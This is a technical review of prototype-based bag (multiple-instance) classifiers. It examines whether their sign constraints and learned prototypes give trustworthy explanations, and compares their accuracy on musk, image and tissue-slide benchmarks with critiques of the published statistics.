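The best published evidence on the cost comes from Dhrubo and colleagues, whose co-authors include Raff and Holt. They built a neural network intended to respect the standard assumption and reported test AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915 on the three tests. They then compared it with DSMIL, an unconstrained method, on six collections of medical images:

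| Collection | Constrained network (AUC) | DSMIL (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 (breast slides) | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| TCGA (lung slides) | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| RSNA-SMBC (mammograms) | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| BTMD (brain scans) | 0.870 | 0.984 |
| PANDA (prostate slides) | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| RSNA-ICH (brain haemorrhage) | 0.922 | 0.960 |

The unconstrained method had the higher AUC on four of the six. Dhrubo and colleagues argue that such methods "cheat" by using signals that the assumption rules out, and may do worse outside the laboratory. They don't test this. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the constraint.

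It is also unclear what their network computes, because the text and the printed algorithm differ. According to the text, the network finds the best-matching instance for each of several learned concepts, then takes the lowest of these match scores. Extra instances can't lower the result, but the bag must match every concept, which is stricter than the standard assumption. The printed algorithm instead takes the lowest value over the instances, so extra instances could never raise the score. That version could hardly have passed the marker test, so the program presumably follows the text.

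A cleaner experiment would train the prototype-distance classifier with and without the constraint on the same data. Neither of its papers reports one.

### Rules under which absence should count

The constraint is appropriate only if the standard assumption, or something close to it, is true. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, describe problems for which it isn't. In their example, a desert photograph has sand and no water, an ocean photograph has water and no sand, and a beach photograph has both. Adding a patch of water to a desert photograph should therefore change its label to beach.

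The prototype-distance classifier can learn the desert rule if it has a positive coefficient for water. Suppose the distance to a prototype is 0 when the photograph contains a match and 5 when it doesn't. The score −2 − φ_sand + φ_water is then 3 for a desert, −2 for a beach and −7 for an ocean. With no positive coefficients, a beach would always score at least as high as a desert.

Foulds and Frank also describe a hierarchy of increasingly general rules, which they illustrate with a locked door and a bunch of keys:

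| Rule | When the bag is positive | The door |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It contains at least one positive instance | One lock, and any key that fits will do |
| Presence-based | It contains every required kind of instance | Several locks, each needing its own key |
| Threshold-based | It contains enough of each required kind | Several copies of each lock, which use up the keys |
| Count-based | It contains enough of each kind but not too many | A jailer also turns away anyone with too many keys of one kind |

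The count-based rule requires a kind of instance to be absent if its upper limit is zero. Another generalisation defines "repulsion points" and allows a positive bag to come close to only a limited number of them. A prototype with a positive coefficient on its distance is a softer version of a repulsion point.

Raff and Holt's strongest conclusion is therefore too broad. They call a classifier that fails the basic marker test "invalid as a MIL algorithm under all circumstances". But "positive if there are no markers" is a valid count-based rule that fits the training bags perfectly, so a classifier designed for count-based rules could reasonably learn it. A classifier that fails the test is unsuitable when we know the standard assumption holds, for example when a slide is malignant only if it contains cancer cells.

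The assumption also makes it important which class we call positive. In an unconstrained logistic regression, swapping the labels only reverses the signs of the coefficients and intercept. Foulds and Frank saw similar symmetry in their earlier experiments with MILES on a problem about the direction of trains. That problem fits the standard assumption with one choice of positive class but not the other, yet the usual version of MILES was 74.0% accurate either way. With the sign constraint, the user has to choose the right class as positive.

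Sometimes neither class is the natural choice for the positive one. One lung cancer dataset that Rymarczyk and colleagues used to test ProtoMIL has 504 slides of adenocarcinoma and 512 of squamous cell carcinoma. If adenocarcinoma is the positive class, a close match to a squamous prototype is good evidence against it, so a positive coefficient on that distance makes sense. But with raw distances, a slide that resembles neither subtype gets a much higher adenocarcinoma score for not looking squamous. A similarity score that levels off at large distances would avoid this.

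Even in this case, evidence against a label may not be necessary. If every slide contains exactly one of the two subtypes, finding adenocarcinoma is enough to decide the label. Prototypes of the other subtype help mainly when the match to adenocarcinoma is uncertain.

### Starting weights that favour presence

Networks with prototypes for every class are often designed to explain a classification by what is present. In ProtoPNet, a bird-recognition network, Chen and colleagues hold the weights at their starting values, 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other, while the network and the prototypes learn. A prototype that resembles the wrong birds then increases the loss, so training pushes it towards features typical of its own species. If the weights could change from the start, training might instead give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that the lack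 of a match would count as evidence for that species.

Rymarczyk and colleagues use the same starting weights for bags in ProtoMIL. They write that these weights, together with the training procedure, lead to explanations of the form "this looks like that" instead of "this does not look like that".

This doesn't enforce the standard assumption, however. With two classes, the log-odds depend on the difference between the two class scores. If s_+ and s_− are a bag's similarities to one positive and one negative prototype, the starting weights give

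$$(1 \cdot s_+ - 0.5\, s_-) - (-0.5\, s_+ + 1 \cdot s_-) = 1.5\, s_+ - 1.5\, s_- .$$

Resembling the negative prototype counts against the positive label exactly as strongly as resembling the positive prototype counts for it. In Raff and Holt's test, a negative prototype could end up matching the marker.

Both methods also retrain the final layer later, so the starting weights can change. *ProtoMask* (2025) finds that ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoPool, struggle to avoid negative weights there. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains that PIP-Net allows only positive weights in its final layer, to ensure positive reasoning. *MedicalPatchNet* compares the result to a scoring sheet on which prototypes can only add points for a class. This guarantee applies to each class score separately, and a match that adds points for one class still lowers the probability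 of the others.

Other researchers use negative evidence deliberately. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes NP-ProtoPNet, which can also reject a class because an image lacks the expected patterns. Its developers demonstrated it on chest X-rays of possible Covid-19 cases. The danger is that negative evidence may dominate. The network may choose class D mainly because the image looks very unlike A, B and C, even though it looks only slightly like D.

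Absence can also be informative for reasons that have little to do with the object itself. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) includes a photograph of a cardinal, a woodland bird. The classifier uses the lack of water in the background as evidence that the bird comes from an inland region. That may improve accuracy on typical photographs, but a bird photographed beside a pond can still be a cardinal.

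## Whether a prototype means what it looks like

A classifier that uses missing water as evidence about a cardinal gives a sensible explanation only if its prototype stands for water. We can read a coefficient as evidence about water, tumours or the digit 9 only if we know that instances near the prototype show that thing and instances further away don't. How hard this is to establish depends on whether the classifier measures distances between images, lists of measurements or neural network embeddings.

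### Prototypes that a person can look at

If a classifier compares images pixel by pixel, its prototypes are also images that people can view, but they may not look like real ones. Many bags influence the same prototype during training, so it tends to end up somewhere between their nearest instances. If the members of a cluster have an average squared distance of s² from its centre, two members chosen at random have an average squared distance of 2s² from each other. The centre is therefore closer to the cluster's members, on average, than a typical member is, even when it doesn't look like a real image, as with the blurred centre of a set of handwritten 9s.

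Pixel distance can also fail to match how similar two images look. A strip of four pixels with one dark stroke might be (0, 1, 0, 0). Moving the stroke one pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 1, 0), at a distance of 1.41 from the original. Erasing the stroke gives a blank strip, at a distance of only 1. The blank strip is therefore closer to the original than the shifted stroke is, even though the shifted stroke looks more like it.

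A prototype can even be useful from far outside the data. Suppose that all instances lie within a few units of (0, 0), and that a bag is positive if any instance has a first feature above zero. Put a single prototype at (100, 0), with a coefficient of −1 and an intercept of 100. The distance from an instance to the prototype is about 100 minus its first feature, so

$$z = 100 - \varphi_1(X) \approx \max_k x_{k1} ,$$

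where x_{k1} is the first feature of instance k. This classifies nearly every bag correctly. But the usual interpretation of the negative coefficient, that positive bags contain something like the prototype, is false, because no instance comes within 90 units of it. The prototype marks a direction, not a kind of instance. A similarity that levels off would prevent this, since it would be practically zero for every bag.

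The best evidence that learned prototypes can differ from real instances comes from time series. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) examines Learning Time-Series Shapelets, the method almost identical to the prototype-distance classifier. It reports that the learned shapelets separate the classes well but often differ from every real piece of a series. A user then can't tell which behaviour in the series led to the decision. Earlier methods avoided this problem by cutting shapelets out of the training series, but an exhaustive search takes a number of steps proportional to n²T⁴ for n series of length T. For 100 series of 100 readings, that is on the order of a trillion steps.

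Wang and colleagues add a second neural network, a discriminator, to make learned shapelets more realistic. Training alternates between improving the classification, teaching the discriminator to tell shapelets from real segments, and adjusting the shapelets so the discriminator confuses the two. Accuracy on the standard benchmarks is comparable to that of similar methods. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes this kind of training as a way to avoid the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

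A realistic shapelet can still mislead. The classifier of Wang and colleagues multiplies the shapelet and the segment number by number and adds up the products, instead of using distances. The shapelet (1, 3, 1) scores 11 against an exact copy of itself but 25 against the flat stretch (5, 5, 5). Minimum distances don't have this flaw. With either kind of classifier, the discriminator may push shapelets away from a rare pattern that matters, because it receives segments drawn at random from the training series, and most of these segments are ordinary.

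### When the prototype is a list of measurements

In the musk data, a prototype is a list of 166 numbers. A chemist can't tell from the list whether the prototype has the features that make a molecule smell of musk, or whether any molecule could take the shape the numbers describe.

Listing the features in which an instance differs most from the prototype is less helpful than it seems, because many small differences can together add more to the distance than one large one. If an instance differs by 2 units in one feature and by 0.3 in each of the other 165, the large difference is the only one a chemist would notice, but it contributes just 4 to the squared distance, or 21% of the total. The small differences together contribute 14.85.

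A musk prototype may also be far from every real shape. Suppose that the features have mean zero and variance one, and that each prototype starts as 166 random numbers with the same mean and variance. Its distance from a typical shape is then about √(2 × 166), or 18. With the preprint's learning rate, each number can change by only about 0.7 during training, so the prototype can move at most 9 units and would still end at least 9 units from that shape. The papers don't specify how the starting values are drawn, so this may not happen in practice. A user can check by comparing the distance from each prototype to its nearest training instance with the usual distance between neighbouring instances. If the first distance is much larger, no training instance is "like" the prototype. Even if it isn't, the prototype may still be a blend of several kinds of instance.

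### Closeness in a neural network's embedding

A neural network trained to classify learns whatever features separate the classes, and a person may not be able to see those features. Two inputs that are close together in the network's embedding may therefore not look alike to a person, even though the embedding is supposed to place similar things close together.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether prototypes mean what they look like in ProtoPNet, a bird-recognition network. ProtoPNet embeds each location in a photograph and, for each prototype, keeps the nearest one. A photograph is in effect a bag of locations, so the results are directly relevant to bag classifiers that use embeddings.

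In one experiment, they took correctly classified photographs and added noise too faint to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise to move a prototype's best match somewhere else, for example from a bird's head to its stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs and counted a success if at least one match moved. This succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first version and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

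This noise is added deliberately and doesn't occur in ordinary photographs. The other experiment is more worrying because the same problem could arise by accident if a data set combined several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files. Three versions of the network were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs. Similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person.

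The explanation for a compressed photograph would show a bird's head next to a prototype of a similar head. It would look convincing but wouldn't show that the match partly depended on compression. Tissue slides could have the same problem if most of the malignant ones came from one scanner. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, made the similarities steadier and brought accuracy to between 75% and 78% on both kinds of test photograph. This method works only for an artefact that the researchers already suspect.

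Projecting prototypes onto real training instances doesn't guarantee that they mean what they look like. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show that a network can recognise bird species with prototypes taken from photographs of cars. Three versions of the network reached accuracies of 77.8%, 83.6% and 85.7% with car prototypes, against 84.5%, 86.1% and 87.2% with bird prototypes. In one explanation, the network matches a bird's eye to a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

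A reference point can be useful for classification without being an example of anything in the data, as with the prototype at (100, 0). The classifier depends on the prototype's position in the embedding, and a car part can have nearly the same position as a bird part. If the prototypes had been birds, a reader would probably have accepted the matches. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias and warn that it also affects their own attempts to explain the car prototypes, such as matching black wings with black car doors.

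### What people make of the matches

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured this bias in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Two of the four methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. Participants judged predictions of bird species without seeing the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

When participants saw one prediction with ProtoPNet's explanation, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The explanations therefore contain some useful information, but people trust them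 much more than they should.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, these ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the network's own similarities. The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than the paper suggests. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between the participants' ratings and the network's similarities because neither correlation is significantly negative. This implies that a negative value would mean agreement. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what we would expect from correlations over just ten points, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

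Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that HIVE takes for granted that each prototype is clear on its own. They separated the two questions. Online workers saw two highlighted image regions and chose which showed an identifying part of the subject, with "both" and "none" as further options. Other tasks asked in the same way whether a prototype and its match showed the same thing. The study covered birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their wild relatives:

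| Method | Prototypes judged clear | Matches judged alike |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

The percentages depend on how strict the workers were, but a clear prototype evidently doesn't guarantee a recognisable match. This matters for the digit demonstration, where the only evidence is that a prototype looks like a 9, and nobody reports whether the images closest to it were 9s.

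In a further test, Davoodi and colleagues showed people a network's ten strongest matches and asked them to guess its prediction. With ProtoPNet, participants guessed correctly 96.0% of the time. But each prototype was labeled with its class number, so participants could go by which number appeared most often and highest on the list. The test also used only images for which those ten prototypes alone produced the network's usual prediction. People can therefore predict a model's output without knowing what its prototypes mean.

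### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Human studies are slow, so researchers have also developed automatic measures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* applies 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image data sets. Some slightly change an image's brightness, colour and sharpness and record how much the best match changes. Others check whether a prototype consistently matches the same labelled part of a bird, such as the beak.

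All three networks did poorly on that last measure. A prototype may seem to represent one thing in a single image but usually represents several across the test set. PIP-Net did best overall. Pruning ProtoPNet removed about 108 of its 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, but it did not reliably remove prototypes of the background. The networks were less accurate than in their original papers, partly because the researchers used the same simplified set-up for all of them, so better-trained versions might have clearer prototypes.

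Lin and Wright propose two scores, coverage and diversity. They count a prototype as covering a part if its highlighted region includes more than 20% of that part. Coverage is then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} ,$$

where precision is the share of prototypes that cover at least one part and recall is the share of parts that at least one prototype covers. If eight of ten prototypes cover parts, and together they cover six of 15 parts, coverage is 0.53. Diversity is

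$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{redundancy} + \text{imbalance}}{2} .$$

Redundancy measures how much the highlighted regions on the same part overlap, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. Besides the gain in diversity described earlier, the best version of Lin and Wright's network raised coverage from ProtoPNet's 0.443 to 0.596. Another network, PixPNet, had the highest diversity (0.450) but the lowest coverage (0.250), so a single score could be misleading.

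As printed, the formulas also give high scores to vague explanations. If all ten prototypes highlight the entire photograph, each one covers every part, so coverage is a perfect 1. Redundancy is 1 and imbalance is 0, which makes diversity 0.5. These useless explanations would score higher than every network in the comparison on both coverage and diversity, so the scores are informative only if the highlighted regions are small.

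*SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) aims to shorten the explanations of an earlier method, InfoDisent, which can spread a prediction over hundreds of prototypes. In one example, the four strongest of InfoDisent's 768 prototypes account for only 30% of the score. SIDE allows only positive weights and removes most of them, which shrinks explanations by more than 90% while keeping accuracy within 0.7 percentage points on data sets of birds, dogs and cars.

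A short explanation can still contain prototypes that are hard to name. One of SIDE's prototypes for picket fences responds to both thick pillars and mushroom stems. Dubovik and colleagues describe this as a shared vertical shape, which is plausible, but the name comes from looking at a few patches. A prototype-distance classifier with ten prototypes is already compact, so testing what each prototype means would improve its explanations more than shortening them further.

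### Which findings apply to bags

Most of these studies concern parts of a photograph, while the instances in a bag are separate items. The table shows how far I would expect each problem to carry over to minimum distances:

| Problem | Instances embedded by a network | Raw features |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype resembles no real instance | Applies | Applies |
| Invisible noise changes the best match | Applies | The size of the noise limits the effect |
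| The match depends on an artefact | Applies | Applies if the artefact changes the features |
| People don't see the match as alike | Likely for images | Possible for images, hard to test for tables |
| The highlighted region misses relevant pixels | Applies only within an instance | Does not apply |

The limit on noise follows from the triangle inequality. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of at most 8/255 per pixel moves a 28-by-28 image by at most 0.88 in Euclidean distance, so its distance to any prototype changes by at most 0.88. Turning one pixel from black to white can change that distance by as much as 1. A neural network, however, can turn the same noise into a large change in the embedding.

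Evidence is easier to locate in a bag than in a single photograph. In ProtoPNet, the embedding of one location can depend on a much wider area of the photograph, so the highlighted rectangle may be wrong. If a program embeds each patch of a slide separately, the minimum distance is computed from the nearest patch alone, although it is still unknown which part of that patch mattered.

Scores that use labelled parts can be adapted to bags if the instances are labelled, as they are in some data sets. In the colon cancer data that Rymarczyk and colleagues used, experts sorted 22,444 cell nuclei into four types, and each instance is a patch centred on one nucleus. A researcher could find the nearest nucleus to a prototype in each test image and count how many of these nuclei are of the same type. This would show whether the prototype stands for one of the four types, but not whether it stands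 for something the experts didn't label.

### Giving a prototype a name

Projection is a reasonable first step because it replaces a blur or an impossible molecule with a real instance. The distance the prototype moves is worth reporting, since after a long move the real instance may be a poor substitute. But even a small move doesn't show which property of the instance matters. Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge this about ProtoMIL and show the three nearest training patches next to each prototype.

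Showing several of a prototype's nearest neighbours makes it easier to see what they have in common. They should come from different bags, because the three nearest molecular shapes may be almost identical shapes of the same molecule. It also helps to show instances just beyond the reference distance. For a prototype with a coefficient of −1 and a reference distance of 2, these could be at distances of 2.1 to 2.3, where a match counts slightly against the label. If the near patches show tumours with ink and the slightly more distant ones show tumours without it, the prototype probably responds to the ink.

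This comparison fails if every tumour patch in the collection has ink on it. The user then has to edit a patch and measure its distance from the prototype again. Suppose a patch is 0.4 units from the prototype. If removing the ink increases the distance to 2.6, but replacing the tumour with normal tissue increases it only to 0.5, the prototype responds mainly to ink. For a table of measurements, the user can instead set one group of features to their average values. However, edits can create instances unlike any real one, and a network may react to traces of the editing.

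Another way to check a supposed tumour prototype is to look at the labels of the bags its neighbours come from, which ProtoMIL uses for pruning. If half the slides are malignant, six neighbours from different slides would all come from malignant slides by chance 1.6% of the time. With ten unrelated prototypes, this would happen for at least one of them about 15% of the time. The check should use new bags, because training has already used the labels of the old ones to place the prototypes.

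An ink prototype could still pass this check perfectly. Bag size can also distort the result. In the earlier example, positive bags have 99 instances and negative bags have nine, so if the two classes are equally common, 11 of every 12 instances come from positive bags. The neighbours of almost any prototype would therefore come mostly from positive bags.

People should name a prototype before they see its coefficient or the labels of the bags. Otherwise, someone who knows that a match counts towards malignancy will tend to find something malignant in the pictures. A second person can then test the name on new instances. They see 20 pairs, each with one instance close to the prototype and one far from it, and use only the name to decide which is closer. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time.

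A name that passes this test predicts distance in that collection, but the named property may not cause the closeness. For example, "tumour" would pass even if ink caused the closeness, as long as tumours and ink always occurred together. If nobody can find a name that passes, the coefficient isn't evidence about any known concept.

To check how much the names people give depend on the learned prototypes, a researcher could replace those prototypes with random training instances, refit the coefficients and ask people to name the new set without telling them about the change. If accuracy hardly falls, the classifier didn't need the original prototypes. If people also name the random prototypes with equal confidence, their confidence in the original names isn't evidence that those names are right.

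## Accuracy and explanations compared with other bag classifiers

If nobody can name the prototypes, there is little reason to choose the prototype-distance classifier unless it is more accurate than the alternatives. Its two papers show that it is competitive on small data sets, but they don't test it on large tissue slides, which most recent work on explaining bag classifiers uses.

### Five small data sets

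Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured accuracy on the two musk data sets and on three sets of photographs, in which the task is to recognise foxes, tigers or elephants. Each model had 24 prototypes:

| Data set | Bags | Prototype distances | Attention pooling | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First musk set | 92 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| Second musk set | 102 | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.903 |
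| Fox | 200 | 0.691 | 0.615 | 0.630 |
| Tiger | 200 | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| Elephant | 200 | 0.920 | 0.868 | 0.872 |

On the first musk set, the prototype method classifies one or two more bags correctly than attention pooling. On the other sets, it classifies 9 to 15 more correctly, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The preprint reports a "standard error" for each accuracy, such as 0.060 for Elephant, but these numbers are probably standard deviations across test folds. Ten-fold cross-validation on 200 bags tests 20 bags at a time. If a classifier is right 92% of the time, its accuracy on 20 bags has a standard deviation of √(0.92 × 0.08/20), or 0.061. The same formula gives 0.103 for Fox, where the preprint reports 0.100. The average accuracies are therefore probably more precise than the label suggests, since the standard error of a 92% accuracy on 200 bags is about 0.02.

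The accuracies may still be too high. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that they used the same parameters for every data set, but they list different learning rates for each. If test results influenced those choices, the comparison favours their method.

In the journal version, Sivrikaya and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.892 for Tiger, which gives some reason for suspicion. Half the Tiger bags are positive, so a model with 91.6% accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.916 from its yes-or-no predictions alone, and usually a higher one from its full ranking of the bags. The journal's models were therefore probably less accurate than the preprint's. The drop could be because they had at most ten prototypes instead of 24, or because the program tuned their settings on training bags only.

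### Seventy-one data sets

Sivrikaya and colleagues also ran a much wider test, on molecules, photographs, texts, web pages and bird recordings. They mention 68 data sets in the body of the paper, but their results table has 71. They compared their classifier with eight others by AUC, and it came second.

The mean-minimum distance between bags, Cheplygina and colleagues' measure that averages the nearest-instance distances, ranked first. It had a higher AUC than the prototype-distance classifier on 46 data sets. The paper reports a higher AUC for the prototype-distance classifier on the other 25, although one of these is a tie to three decimal places.

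The prototype-distance classifier ranks second on AUC. The average ranks, calculated from the published values, are about 2.9 for the mean-minimum distance, 3.5 for the prototype-distance classifier and 4.1 for miFV, which summarises each bag statistically. Ranks must differ by 1.43 to be significant in the paper's test, so the second method can't be separated from the first or the third.

The results also depend heavily on the type of data:

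| Data | Data sets | Prototype distances better | Mean-minimum distance better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corel photographs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Web recommendations | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Bird recordings | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Others | 9 | 5 | 3 (one tie) |

The 20 Corel tasks all use the same 2,000 photographs, with a different category as the positive class each time, and the 13 bird tasks share 548 recordings. The significance test treats every task as independent, so it overstates the evidence. A benchmark with more bird tasks and fewer Corel tasks could have reversed the order of the top two classifiers.

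MILES differs from the prototype-distance classifier mainly in that it selects real training instances as prototypes and uses similarities that level off. The prototype-distance classifier had the higher AUC on 49 of the 71 data sets, including all 20 newsgroups, but MILES did better on all 13 bird tasks. On Swainson's thrush, for example, MILES had an AUC of 0.968, against 0.771 for the prototype-distance classifier. Learning prototypes freely is therefore not always better than selecting them.

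The results table in Sivrikaya and colleagues' paper supports the view that their classifier is robust, but contradicts their claim that it matches or outperforms all the well-known methods. Its lowest AUC on any data set was 0.678, compared with 0.614 for miFV, which had the next-best minimum. The mean-minimum distance fell to 0.326 on one newsgroup, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The prototype-distance classifier is also compact. On the Corel data, it compares a new bag with at most ten prototypes, while the mean-minimum distance requires comparing the bag with about 1,800 training bags. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for an explanation with ten terms.

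The size of that loss is hard to judge because Sivrikaya and colleagues took the results for the other eight methods from an earlier study. They used the same cross-validation splits, which makes the comparison fairer, but they tuned their own classifier separately for each data set, and the other methods may have had less tuning. None of the eight uses attention, so the only evidence against attention pooling comes from the five small data sets in the preprint.

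The accuracy results and the readable examples also come from different models. The digit demonstration uses two prototypes and minimum distances. On the second musk set, accuracy was poor with fewer than six prototypes, and the pseudocode for the benchmark averages distances. No published accuracy figure is clearly for a model as simple as the one in the demonstration.

### ProtoMIL on tissue slides

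ProtoMIL, the slide classifier of Rymarczyk and colleagues, keeps the prototypes but replaces the minimum with attention pooling. A neural network first turns each patch x_k into a small grid of embeddings z, one for each part of the patch. The similarity between the patch and prototype p_d is

$$s_{kd} = \max_z \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_d \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_d \rVert^2 + \varepsilon} ,$$

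where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2. At distance 1 the similarity is 0.69, and at distance 3 it is 0.11, so it levels off near zero.

Each patch now has one similarity per prototype. The attention network computes a weight a_k from these similarities, and the slide's similarity to prototype d is the weighted average

$$S_d = \sum_k a_k s_{kd} .$$

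A final linear layer turns the values S_d into class scores.

Averaging makes the model depend on its attention weights. Camelyon16 slides have 8,871 patches on average, so if all patches had equal weight, one perfect match to a tumour prototype would add only about 0.001 to S_d. The match has a substantial effect only if the attention network gives that patch a large weight. A minimum distance or a maximum similarity would count a single match in full without attention weights.

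Rymarczyk and colleagues compared ProtoMIL with several other methods. The table shows the AUC for four of them, including TransMIL, a transformer that lets patches influence one another:

| Data set | ProtoMIL | TransMIL | Attention pooling | Highest instance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 (breast) | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| TCGA-NSCLC (lung) | 0.918 | 0.960 | 0.865 | 0.946 |
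| TCGA-RCC (kidney) | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| Bisque (breast) | 0.886 | not reported | 0.856 | 0.612 |
| Colon Cancer | 0.932 | not reported | 0.973 | 0.914 |

ProtoMIL's lead over TransMIL on Camelyon16 is smaller than ProtoMIL's standard error of 0.007, and its accuracy there was lower, at 87.3% against 88.4%. On the lung and kidney slides, it did worse than even the simple method that takes the highest instance score. The paper describes the result on Bisque as significantly better than all the others, but with 58 images the standard error is 0.033, about the size of the lead over attention pooling. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so differences in how the patches were embedded may explain some of the gaps.

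The prototype-distance classifier had an AUC of 0.908 on what appears to be the same set of 58 breast images used to test ProtoMIL, with each instance described by 708 features. ProtoMIL's AUC was lower, at 0.886, but the features and splits differed, and 58 images are too few to tell which method is better.

### Prototypes that don't make the decision

*TPMIL* (Yang, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) makes its prediction by attention pooling and uses prototypes only to help train the embeddings. There is one prototype for each tumour type and one for normal tissue. If a patch on a glioblastoma slide has a rescaled attention weight of 0.8, *TPMIL* gives it a provisional label of 80% glioblastoma and 20% normal. Training then moves the patch's embedding and the prototypes so that the distances between them fit this label.

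Adding the prototypes improved accuracy only slightly. The AUC rose from 0.9393 to 0.9417 on brain tumours and from 0.9783 to 0.9799 on lung cancer.

Yang and colleagues also colour each patch of a slide by its distance to a prototype, and present the resulting map as a more accurate explanation than an attention map. Clinicians compared the two kinds of map on one slide for each of three tumour types. The distance maps emphasised artefacts less on two of the slides, and on the third they highlighted dead tissue typical of glioblastoma.

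These maps may be more plausible, but they don't explain the prediction. Deleting every prototype after training would not change the model's output for any slide. A patch with an artefact can have a high attention weight and affect the prediction while appearing pale on the distance map. In that case the attention map would be more informative, because it would reveal the problem.

Some newer slide models also separate the prototypes from the decision. *FOCUS* (2026), a model for brain tissue examined during surgery, predicts with attention and then groups patch embeddings into ten clusters. It calls the cluster centres prototypes and measures which ones are common on slides with a particular molecular status. *Libra-MIL* (2025) builds its prototypes into the model, some from images and some from text, but estimates their contributions afterwards from gradients.

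In *Multimodal Feature Prototype Learning for Interpretable and Discriminative Cancer Survival Prediction*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead remove the final linear layer from existing survival models and predict risk from similarity to prototypes. They report better results than leading survival models on four cancer data sets. However, each prototype represents a whole patient, with slide and genetic data merged into one vector, so a match shows which past patient the new one resembles but not which patch or gene made them similar.

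### Results with newer feature extractors

The network that embeds the patches has become at least as important as the method that combines them. Researchers now usually use a large network already trained on tissue images, without training it further.

Sun and colleagues used one such network, CONCH, in a 2025 model that is also named ProtoMIL but works differently. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned components, produces a list of "concepts" for each patch. Of 2,048 possible concepts, only 74 were ever active, and a typical patch had about ten. The contribution of concept i to a class score is

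$$\kappa_i = w_i \sum_k a_k h_{ki} ,$$

where h_ki is the strength of the concept in patch k, a_k is the patch's attention weight and w_i is the concept's coefficient for that class. To show what a concept means, the program displays the ten patches in which it is strongest.

With the same embeddings behind every model, the AUC results were:

| Model | Camelyon16 | PANDA (prostate) |
|---|---|---|
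| Attention pooling | 0.908 | 0.953 |
| CLAM, an extension of attention pooling | 0.966 | 0.979 |
| TransMIL | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| Additive MIL | 0.883 | 0.958 |
| Concept model | 0.918 | 0.970 |
| Concept model without unwanted concepts | 0.913 | 0.964 |

The concept model did better than plain attention pooling on both data sets but worse than CLAM and TransMIL. Sun and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of the best models, which is fair for PANDA but generous for Camelyon16, where CLAM is ahead by 0.048.

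The last row shows a practical benefit of readable parts, which is that people can identify and remove unwanted ones. On the prostate slides, three of the ten concepts that contributed most had no diagnostic value and reflected blurred areas or the edges of the tissue. Sun and colleagues set these and other unwanted concepts to zero and retrained the model, which lowered the AUC by about 0.005. A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found on Camelyon16 and 86% of those on PANDA each showed a single tissue feature. A user of the prototype-distance classifier could remove an ink prototype and refit in the same way, if someone had recognised it as ink.

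Results from different papers are hard to compare. Published AUCs for attention pooling on Camelyon16 include 0.865 in the table of Rymarczyk and colleagues, 0.908 here and 0.957 in the software library of Castro-Macías and colleagues. The highest and lowest of these differ by 0.092, which is 23 times ProtoMIL's lead over TransMIL on the same slides.

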